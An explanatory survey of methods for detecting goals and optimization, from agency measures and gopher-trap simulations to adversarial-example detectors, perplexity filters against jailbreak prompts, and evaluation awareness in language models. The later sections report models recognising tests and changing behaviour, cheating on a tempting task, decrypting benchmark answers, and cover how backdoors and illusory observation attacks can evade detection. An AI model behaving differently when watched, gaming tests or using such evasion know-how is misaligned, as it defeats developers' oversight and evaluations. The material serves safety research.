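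They also searched for the best-fitting goal without specifying one. The resulting score stayed between 32 and 36 regardless of the target's size, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, and a goal that included only those squares explained its behaviour better than the real goal did. An observer would have correctly concluded that the agent was pursuing a goal, but described that goal too narrowly. The search can also miss the best explanation. With one target square, its best score was 34.3, although the real goal scored 37.8.

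MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its score for the nearer outcome will be at least as high as its score for the distant one. So an observer can find evidence of a plan without waiting for the distant outcome. But for the same reason, the score can't always distinguish a means from an end, which the experiments in *Discovering Agents* are designed to do.

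A record alone is also not enough to compute the score. It shows what the system did, but the score depends on what other behaviour would have led to as well, which MacDermott and colleagues find out by running that behaviour in the simulation. The score also depends on the choice of variables. If goals may refer to a system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because its goal can be defined as doing exactly what it does. This is the painted target again, and they avoid it by measuring goals over outcomes instead.

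### Tests on language models

Another approach considers many possible goals at once. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares how likely a pattern of behaviour is if it was chosen as a good way to reach a random goal with how likely it is if it was itself chosen at random. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small decision problems and trained a program to distinguish the two kinds of behaviour. The most useful clue was whether the behaviour included actions that left the system where it was, which are less common when the system must move to reach its goal. Judged by this clue alone, an agent whose goal was to stay in its present state would look random.

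Xu and Rivera also tried to detect goal-directedness inside language models. They compared models that learned from one word fragment in each text with models that learned from all of them, on the theory that rare rewards encourage longer planning. A classifier could distinguish the two groups by their internal activity, even on a new set of mathematics problems. This shows that the training left a recognisable trace, but it is much weaker evidence that one group was more goal-directed.

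Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals have a recognisable form inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to work out from each network's internal numbers which task it had learned, but did no better than chance. They conclude that different networks can pursue the same goal in very different ways. They may be right, but failing to read raw numbers in simple networks doesn't show that better methods would also fail.

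In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of evidence. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a target square in grids of different sizes. It made more mistakes in larger grids and grids with more walls, but did equally well when they rotated or reflected a grid. We would expect these results from a system that is trying to reach the target and sometimes fails.

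The researchers then added a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. From this behaviour alone, an observer might conclude that the model had a second goal of collecting keys, but it might instead have had a habit of treating keys as useful, or have misunderstood the task.

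Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour needs support from internal evidence, partly because a system can fail from lack of ability as well as lack of interest. They examined the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the target. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence can help distinguish a system that is mistaken about its surroundings from one that has a different goal, but only someone with access to the system's internals can gather it.

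### Does agency depend on the observer?

All these methods require choices that the behaviour itself doesn't settle. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable, because agency exists only relative to a frame of reference. The frame consists of four choices:

- **Boundary:** A person's stick could be part of the agent or part of its surroundings.
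- **Source of action:** Whether a system causes its own actions can depend on which variables the observer includes.
- **Goal:** Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of outputting 20 degrees, and an agent that cares about nothing could do anything at all.
- **Adaptation:** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

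Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, but their examples are convincing. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar problem in *Discovering Agents*. Its method requires the observer to label some variables as "mechanisms", and it can find an agent in a model with these labels but none in essentially the same model without them.

An observer who can look inside a system still needs a frame for interpreting it. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs and goals. They find that even a machine with no outputs can meet this test, although its "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

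Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants that piece, any cheese or any food. They also imagine a mouse near a black hole, where every path ends in the same place, so a mouse that wants to get there moves no differently from one that doesn't.

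The question is still meaningful despite these objections. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but the car has a definite, measurable speed relative to the road. Similarly, once an observer has fixed the boundary, the variables and the possible goals, it is a matter of fact which description best predicts the behaviour. An experimenter can swap the cheese for bread to find out whether the mouse wants cheese or just food. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, as with most scientific conclusions. The black hole example shows only that some situations provide no evidence.

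Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest we could choose between them by how well they predict or explain behaviour. Saying that a working thermostat regulates the temperature lets us predict what will happen when someone opens a window, but saying that the broken thermostat has a goal adds nothing to the statement that it always outputs 20 degrees. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions.

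The freedom to choose a frame creates a risk of false positives, as the choice of enzymes did in the dispute over SARS-CoV-2. A fair test has to fix the frame in advance or correct for the number of frames tried.

The choice of variables matters especially when the optimizer is hidden. *Discovering Agents* notes that if a model leaves out a real decision but includes its direct effects, the method will label those effects as decisions. Suppose somebody in another room adjusts a heater's dial to keep a house warm, and the observer's model includes the dial but not the person. The method could correctly detect that something is pursuing a goal, but it would identify the dial as the decision-maker.

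## Can AI systems tell when their inputs or surroundings were designed?

In the tests described so far, the observer was usually a person examining a record, but researchers have also tested computer programs as observers. The programs do very well in an artificial world where they have an exact model of what an undesigned room looks like. They do less well with altered images and text. The evidence is hardest to interpret when a language model has to determine whether its task is real or a test.

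### Gophers and traps

In *The Gopher's Gambit*, Hom, Maina-Kilaas and colleagues (2021) simulated gophers that visit up to fifty rooms, one after another. Every room contains food, and the gopher can either enter and try to eat or move on. Some rooms are traps that people designed to kill gophers, and the rest are random arrangements of the same parts.

Each room is a grid of twelve cells. Three always hold the door, a patch of floor and the food. The other nine can each hold any of 91 pieces, which are bare floor, wires or laser guns. That makes 91⁹, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁷, possible rooms. When a gopher enters, the door sends a pulse, and a gun fires if matching wires carry the pulse to it. Random rooms rarely work as traps, hitting the gopher 6.4% of the time and killing it 1.9% of the time.

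Some gophers can test a room before they enter. They calculate its "coherence", which is the number of places where two neighbouring pieces fit together divided by the number of wires and guns. Their null model is that every possible room is equally likely. A room's score is Montañez's version of functional information, with coherence as the function, and includes his correction, which subtracts about 5.4 bits. The gopher treats a room as designed if it scores at least 13.29 bits. By Montañez's bound, a random room has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring that high.

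The test did much better than the bound guarantees. Hom and colleagues generated 20 million random rooms, and only 17 reached the threshold, fewer than one in a million. All 63 designed traps reached it, though their designers had been aiming only to kill gophers reliably, not to make the traps coherent.

Under the standard settings, one room in five was a designed trap, and gophers starved if they went too long without eating. Just over 11% of the gophers with the test survived all fifty rooms, compared with 0.4% of those without it.

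A gopher that skips rooms might live longer just because it takes fewer risks. To check this, Hom and colleagues added "cautious" gophers, which labelled rooms as traps equally often but at random. In a mixture of designed and random rooms, these gophers died sooner and ate less than the gophers with the test, so caution alone doesn't explain the advantage.

The test was almost perfect, yet nearly nine in ten of the gophers that used it died, about 45% from starvation and 44% from lasers. A gopher about to starve will enter a room even if the test has identified it as a trap. Random rooms also kill gophers on 1.9% of visits, so forty visits would kill more than half of them. The test can't prevent these deaths because it only detects whether a room was designed, not whether it is dangerous. For the same reason, it would make gophers avoid a harmless room that a friendly designer had wired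 up neatly.

The false alarm rate is low mainly because the null model was exactly true. The researchers drew each undesigned room at random from all the possible rooms, as the test assumes. If loose wires in this world tended to snap together like magnets, undesigned rooms would often be coherent, and nobody could predict the false alarm rate without studying how the wires behave.

An exact null model also makes the base rate matter much less. If only one room in a thousand were designed, about 99.9% of the gophers' alarms would still be correct. The equivalent figure for GUARDIAN, the system for detecting engineered DNA, was about 1.2%.

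### Images altered to fool a classifier

Nobody can list every photograph that an image classifier might receive, so a detector for real inputs has to learn what is normal from examples. It looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. A program usually finds the alteration by searching for the small change that most increases the model's error. An optimizer therefore produces these inputs, and the model receives only the result.

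Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must differ statistically from a model's training data, because otherwise the model would classify them correctly. They looked for the difference with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. Their version calculates many functions of the data, averages each one separately over the two sets, and takes the largest gap between the averages. It then compares this gap with the gaps that arise by chance when both sets come from the same source.

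Researchers tried a test for adversarial examples on handwritten digits, Android apps and medical data. For most attacks, the test flagged batches of 50 adversarial examples in all 200 repetitions. It needed only 10 examples for one attack and 100 for another. It correctly left batches of ordinary data unflagged about 95% of the time. It could not detect one attack on the digits, which changed about one pixel per image, even in batches of 500.

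The test can show that something is wrong with a batch but not which inputs are responsible. It also reacts to differences that have nothing to do with an attack. The average gap was 0.11 for untouched digits, 0.28 for the weaker version of one attack, and 0.31 for digits that the researchers had only mirrored, so mirroring moved the images further from the training data than an optimizer did.

### Detection and classification

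Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples and classifying them correctly are closely linked problems. Many researchers had assumed that detection would be easier. Suppose a detector classifies clean images correctly and, when someone changes an image by any amount up to ε, either still classifies it correctly or rejects it. Then we can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is correct for all changes up to ε/2.

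The classifier first runs the detector and uses its label if the detector accepts the image. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original clean image is within ε/2. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the classifier's label is correct.

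Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. The theorem also works in the other direction, so a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε.

The search would take far too long to be a practical way to build a better classifier. But it needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. An impressive claim about detection should therefore be about as surprising as the matching claim about classification.

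Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. The results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of a size at which the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and attacks optimized against a detector have often evaded it.

The theorem applies to verdicts on single inputs, and a batch provides more evidence. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) improved on the earlier batch tests by measuring how widely the inputs are spread and how unstable the model's response is when they add a little random noise. These are their results, at a 5% false alarm rate, for small images in which each colour value could change by at most 4 steps out of 255.

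| Batch of images | Share of batches flagged |
|---|---|
| 10 images, all adversarial | 100% |
| 10 images, all adversarial, from an optimizer that knew the test | 82% |
| 20 images, all adversarial, from an optimizer that knew the test | 99.8% |
| 50 images, 40% adversarial | 90% |
| 50 images, 20% adversarial | 35% |
| 50 images, none adversarial | 4% |

The best rival method flagged 75% of the batches in the first row, so the new test is a real improvement. The results also show that an optimizer is much easier to detect when it has altered every input than when it has altered a few among many. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test, like the one from 2017, detects a difference from the reference images rather than an attack. A harmless change, such as a new camera, could also set it off.

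### Machine-optimized text

An optimizer can also search for text that makes a language model ignore its safety training. Early programs of this kind produced gibberish, which suggested a simple test. A language model gives a probability to each fragment of a text, given the fragments before it. Perplexity summarises how improbable the whole text is:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln(probability of each fragment))

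If the model gives every fragment a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), a perplexity filter caught every optimized prompt in the main test and let through every plainly worded request in the comparison set. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text, but not against attacks that produced readable text. It also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which are naturally improbable.

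Perplexity measures only how improbable a text is under a model of ordinary writing. As with the coins in the jar, detecting optimization also depends on how probable the text would be if an optimizer had written it. Perplexity filters worked in 2023 because the optimizers of the day happened to write gibberish.

### Can language models recognise a test?

Developers test language models before releasing them, often by inventing a situation and watching what the model does. Like the gopher, a model in such a test may have surroundings that somebody arranged for a purpose it can't see. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

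Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and tested whether nine leading models could tell them apart. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model scored 0.83, below a simple human baseline of 0.92. The top score rose to 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps.

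Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. The twelve models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89. They compared models over time from three companies, and each company's newest model scored highest. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the transcripts and questions had changed.

Li and colleagues also found two problems with such measurements. First, the wording of the questions mattered. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, which is a lot when the best and worst scores differ by 0.13. Second, the transcripts of ordinary use came from several AI models, and which model had produced a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, when it should have explained none. Some of the apparent skill at recognising tests may therefore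 be a reaction to a model's style. The neural network trained on plasmids had a similar weakness, since it had probably learned to recognise vectors rather than engineering in general.

Even a score of 0.89 would not let a model be confident that it was in a test. If the ratings for test and ordinary transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, a model with that score could correctly identify about 81% of tests and 81% of ordinary conversations. If one conversation in a thousand were a test, only about one in 240 of the conversations it labelled as tests would actually be tests. Inside a developer's testing programme, where nearly everything is a test, almost all of those labels would be correct.

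### How often models notice without a prompt

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both could tell tests from real use when asked. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what models do spontaneously. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

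One way to measure spontaneous awareness is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. The rates vary widely. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) studied a different question but counted such remarks as a check, and reported rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

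AI models seem to be noticing safety tests more often. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. The same month, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

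A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written reasoning gives only a minimum for how often this happens. Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) quoted the company's latest figures for the share of test transcripts in which the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice.

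| Model | Share of test transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema found the wording of the results confusing and complained that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. The figures have another limitation. Every transcript came from a test, so they are a kind of sensitivity. Without knowing how often the same models mistake ordinary use for a test, we can't say how well they tell the two apart.

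### Why it matters for trusting evaluations

A safety test is useful only if a model behaves the same way in the test as it does in real use. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in only 1% of those, but misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and of tests it doesn't recognise. Its developers will measure a rate of 2.8%. If a later version recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, they will measure about 1.5%. The model will seem much safer, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

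It is less clear whether real models behave this way. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. This correlation may not be causal, because a blatantly harmful request may both look like a test and deserve a refusal. Experiments that directly change a model's awareness are better evidence, but their results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one that found effects that differed in size and direction between models. Another found that adding or removing remarks about a test in the reasoning of openly available models had little effect on their answers.

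*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, reports a large effect for one model. The author gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a statement that it was part of a benchmark. With the statement, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author used a single task and calls the work very tentative. If the result holds up, older studies that found little effect may not be a good guide to newer models.

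Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

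This suggests that a model's inference about what the tester wants can matter more than whether it detects the test. A model may correctly detect that someone designed its surroundings and still be wrong about why. The gophers did not face this problem, since every designer in their world intended to kill them.

Evaluation awareness is already affecting how people use test results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which a model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers, so its score in those cases was weak evidence of its research skill. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges,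 as a limitation of its safety argument, that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model that wrongly suspects a test can do real harm. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it thinks its actions are simulated and have no consequences. Anthropic's guidelines for its models, which cheema quotes, allow them to say that they suspect a test but advise them to "behave as if the consequences may be real". This advice makes sense if tests are rare in ordinary use, because most suspicions of a test there will then be mistaken.

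## Can an optimizer make itself undetectable?

Bomb investigators, art experts and professors who suspect plagiarism all study a product to learn about a maker they didn't see at work. Yampolskiy (2016), in *On the Origin of Samples*, proposed treating all such work as one field, which he named designometry. He suggests it could help an agent, human or artificial, find out whether its environment is natural or engineered. But he argues that in general nobody can determine where a sample came from. If so, an optimizer could hide by producing things that nature might have produced.

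### Two processes that can make anything

Yampolskiy treats every sample, such as a genome, as a string of bits, and asks whether an evolutionary or an engineered algorithm produced it. He argues that either kind can produce any string given unlimited time. An engineer can also measure the statistical properties of natural samples and write a program that generates more like them. The sample alone therefore can't prove which kind of algorithm produced it.

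Yampolskiy adds examples of evidence that fits both evolution and engineering. Flightless birds have wings because evolution hasn't removed them, and aeroplanes have ashtrays because a redesign would cost money. Evolution's lack of foresight can explain the blind spot in the eye, but so can an engineer's incompetence. He suggests removing any bias from background beliefs by giving scientists 50 evolved organisms and 50 engineered ones to sort. He concludes that the problem has no general solution if both kinds of algorithm have unlimited resources and are equally likely beforehand.

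The argument rules out certainty, as Yampolskiy says, but not very strong evidence. Two processes can produce the same result at very different rates. A fair coin and a coin weighted to land heads 80% of the time can both land heads twenty times in a row, but the weighted coin will do it about 12,000 times as often.

Equal priors are a problem only when the likelihood ratio is 1, because the evidence then favors neither process. Unlimited resources could produce a ratio of 1 in two ways. Both processes could eventually print every possible string, which would make the mere existence of any particular string certain under either. Or an engineer could imitate nature so exactly that every sample is as probable from the imitation as from nature itself. Imitation is the more serious threat to detection because it requires an accurate model of nature but not endless time.

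When resources are limited, some samples point clearly to one process. Evolution is slow, so a complex organism on a very young planet would be evidence against evolution. Text can be evidence of design. Scientists have written messages into DNA, from "E=MC2" to whole books. A particular run of 12 DNA letters should occur about 180 times by chance in a random sequence as long as the human genome, but a particular run of 40 letters has less than one chance in 100 trillion of occurring. In *Designometry*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose as an axiom that any object containing writing is an artifact. They admit that writing in an unknown language may be hard to recognise, and the axiom can't be used to detect a maker who left no writing.

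Yampolskiy also asks whether some working parts can't evolve because every intermediate step would harm the organism. He leaves this open, since a genome can change in so many ways that some harmless route may always exist. A mathematical model that treats evolution as a restricted form of learning gives some support for such limits. In the model, evolution can't acquire certain rules with realistic resources, although an ordinary learning program can. An example is a rule that checks whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. Even if every design could evolve, some might still be far more likely to come from an engineer, so Yampolskiy is wrong to conclude that natural and engineered samples would then be impossible to tell apart.

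Outside an experiment, the priors are not equal. Yampolskiy thinks they favour engineering, because early civilisations may have filled the universe with self-reproducing biological robots. He imagines that we send robots to a distant planet, where they eventually forget us. A "Robot Darwin" would see them adapting to their surroundings and reasonably conclude that they had evolved there. The story shows that we can learn little about how life began from evidence of adaptation. But it is a weak basis for estimating the prior, since nobody has observed such a robot species.

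Yampolskiy limits his argument to samples that people examine afterwards. Someone who watches the process at work can be certain what it is.

### The distance between two distributions

An imitation doesn't have to be perfect to be hard to detect. Statisticians measure how close it is by the total variation distance, or TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same result. A test's alarm is itself an event, so its probability can't differ between the two distributions by more than TV. Therefore

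sensitivity ≤ false alarm rate + TV

A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time have a total variation distance of 0.1 on a single toss. If natural and optimized histories are also 0.1 apart, no test that flags 1% of the natural ones can flag more than 11% of the optimized ones.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, applied this to the problem of telling machine-written text from human writing. They derived a limit on a detector's AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination:

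AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The bound comes from the inequality above. Sensitivity can exceed the false alarm rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. The formula is the area under the highest ROC curve these limits allow. If TV is 0.1, the bound is 0.595, barely better than guessing. For some distributions, the best possible AUROC is even lower, such as 0.55 for a single toss of the two coins.

Reliable detection requires distributions that are far apart. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. To catch 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones, TV must be at least 0.89. The theorem holds for any two distributions, so a detector's measured rates also give a lower bound on TV. GUARDIAN, the detector of engineered DNA, found 62% of the engineered samples and flagged 5% of the others. If those rates are accurate, the TV between the two kinds of sample in its test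 was at least 0.57.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect machine text to become harder to detect because better language models should imitate people more closely. They found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution of an artificial language, which was simple enough for them to calculate the distance exactly. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, with the kind of web text it had learned from, and the distance again shrank as the models grew. To make the GPT-2 calculation possible, they sorted word fragments into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups, which discards most of the differences between texts. The trend is plausible for models that only imitate, but developers also train chatbots to answer in a particular style, which may keep their text recognisable.

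### How many samples restore detection

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replies that observers often have more than one sample. Someone who suspects that a social media account is run by a machine can read hundreds of its posts. Each post may be almost uninformative, but the distance between the distributions of human and machine collections approaches 1 as the number of posts grows.

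The fair coin and the 60% coin show how quickly this can happen. In each row below, the test classifies a coin as weighted if it lands heads at least as often as shown.

| Tosses | Heads needed | Weighted coins flagged | Fair coins flagged | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 50% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 56 | 82% | 14% | 0.69 |
| 400 | 221 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 |

Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the number of independent samples needed grows in proportion to

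(1/TV²) × ln(1/(1 − AUROC))

where TV is the distance for one sample and AUROC is the desired performance. Halving the distance therefore requires about four times as many samples. This doesn't contradict Sadasivan and colleagues, whose bound still holds if TV is the distance between whole collections instead of single texts.

The experiments support the general trend, but some of the figures seem too high. When a simple detector received two texts from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If a detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a second equally informative text should raise 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something besides the extra text probably contributed. Chakraborty and colleagues also estimated that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for runs of six words. But they had only 500 passages of each kind, and most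 runs of six words occur just once in so little text, so even two sets of human passages would look very different by that measure.

The samples also have to be independent. A thousand copies of one post contain no more evidence than one copy. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to texts made up of groups of related sentences, such as those on the same topic. Larger groups and stronger dependence within them increase the number of samples needed.

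A single history can supply many samples if the optimizer acted in a similar way on many separate occasions. A long record of an allele's frequency can qualify, because under drift each generation's step is a new random draw. A genome can too, although neighbouring sites share much of their ancestry and so count as fewer samples. The theorem doesn't help with an optimizer that acted only once. If somebody replaced the fair coin with the 60% coin for one toss out of 400, the two possible records are at most 0.1 apart, however long the record is. Zhou and colleagues' tests on batches of images had the same problem, with detection falling sharply when only a few images had been altered.

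A single sample can be enough for an observer to detect optimization. For example, hardly any undesigned process would produce a working car on an uninhabited planet.

### Patterns that no efficient program can find

These limits apply to the best possible test. An observer may be unable to run that test, because it requires calculating the probability of the data under each hypothesis, which can take far too long.

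Cryptographers rely on this difficulty. A common kind of program stretches a short secret key into a long string that looks random, so the program and key together are a very short description of the string. With a 256-bit key, the program can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of a million bits, so the total variation distance between its output and fair coin tosses is almost exactly 1. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every key and almost always recognise the output. But for a well-designed program of this kind, nobody knows an efficient way to find the key, or even an efficient test that distinguishes the output from coin tosses noticeably better than guessing.

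*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an optimizer can hide its work in a trained model in a similar way. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a secret mechanism that lets anyone with the key change the program's decision by altering an application very slightly. The company could then sell approvals to the bank's customers.

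Goldwasser and colleagues proved versions of the theorem for two kinds of observer. If the bank can only try out applications, no efficient method will find one that the program decides differently from a clean program. This version applies to any model. If the bank can also inspect the whole program and its training data, there are still training methods for which no efficient algorithm can tell whether a backdoor is present. Unlike in the dispute over machine-written text, more samples won't help, as long as the bank can process only a realistic number of them.

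The theorem assumes, without proof, that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Cryptographers widely accept such assumptions, and much of modern security relies on them. A bigger limitation is that Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger version only for some fairly simple learning methods, not for the large language models in use today. Still, the theorem shows that a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a trained model is clean, even if experts searched thoroughly.

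Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could require proof that the company trained the model correctly, rather than rely on inspecting the finished model. This is close to Yampolskiy's advice to watch the process at work. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the bank can disable a backdoor without detecting it by adding random noise to each application, but only if it knows roughly how large the secret alterations are.

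How a backdoor gets into a model also affects how well it can be hidden. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who install a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. If a model can learn the attacker's secret rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with as many of those examples can train another model to learn it. So a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models, both sides learned a simple secret rule more easily with more examples, but neither could learn a cryptographically hard one.

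This result concerns reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko points out is a separate problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor, and an observer who suspects nothing is unlikely to have them.

### Altered observations

An optimizer may also interfere with what an agent perceives. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied simulated agents that an adversary misleads by changing their observations. To define how detectable the interference is, they use an idea from Christian Cachin's work on steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. An eavesdropper who has to decide whether a message contains a secret is testing one distribution against another. Cachin measured the security of the hidden message by the relative entropy between them:

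relative entropy of P and Q = average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)), when x comes from P

Here P is the distribution of ordinary messages and Q is the distribution of messages with something hidden in them. A relative entropy of zero means the two distributions are identical, so the eavesdropper can only guess whether a message has something hidden in it.

Relative entropy is an average log likelihood ratio, so it adds up over independent observations. For the fair coin and the 60% coin, it is about 0.020 per toss. If the coin is fair, the likelihood ratio in favour of the fair coin is typically about 8 to 1 after 100 tosses and about 3,500 to 1 after 400.

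Franzmeyer and colleagues compare the history an agent would normally observe, including its own actions, with the history it observes under interference. They call the interference ε-illusory if the relative entropy between the two is at most ε, and perfectly illusory if it is zero. Even an ideal detector with access to everything the agent observed could not detect perfectly illusory interference.

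They tested both kinds on four standard control tasks. The agents had a detector that was trained on normal histories and set to raise a false alarm in about 3% of episodes. The last two columns show how much reward the agents lost to each kind of hidden interference, as a share of their loss to ordinary interference.

| Task | Ordinary interference flagged | ε-illusory flagged | ε-illusory damage | Perfectly illusory damage |
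|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 100% | 3.7% | Over 99% | 96% |
| Holding a pendulum upright | 100% | 3.6% | 66% | 85% |
| Running | 100% | 0% | 67% | 61% |
| Hopping | 96% | 1.6% | 71% | 16% |

The detector flagged the perfectly illusory interference in about 3% of episodes, as often as it flagged undisturbed ones. The rates had to match because the observations had the same distribution. The low rates for the ε-illusory kind are weaker evidence, since they come from a single detector and Franzmeyer and colleagues had adjusted ε to that detector's sensitivity. In the running task the rate was 0%, and over enough episodes the absence of alarms would be suspicious, because undisturbed episodes trigger them about 3% of the time.

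People did no better than the detector. Franzmeyer and colleagues showed ten students a video of each of two systems behaving normally, then asked them whether the system in each of several short clips was the same. The students said it was different in 34.2% of undisturbed clips, 32.4% of clips with ε-illusory interference, and more than 80% of clips with ordinary interference. With only about a hundred judgements of each type, the study could easily have missed a ten-percentage-point difference, so it doesn't show that people can't detect ε-illusory interference at all. The clips of the pole and cart were also only ten frames long, and longer clips would have given the students more evidence.

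### The cost of staying hidden

Total variation distance (TV) limits both an optimizer's influence and an observer's ability to detect it. By definition, an optimizer can't change the probability of any recorded event by more than TV. If it raises the chance of some event from 10% to 90%, the distributions over histories with and without the optimizer are at least 0.8 apart, and a test that looks for the event will have 90% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate. An optimizer with a TV of zero, such as the thermostat set to the temperature the room would have anyway, has not changed the probability of anything in the record.

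The limit is an average over all the occasions when the optimizer might act. Suppose it intervenes one time in ten, each time causing an event that would otherwise happen once in a million tries. The distance is only about 0.1, so most of the time there is nothing to detect. But when the event occurs, the likelihood ratio in favour of the optimizer is about 100,000.

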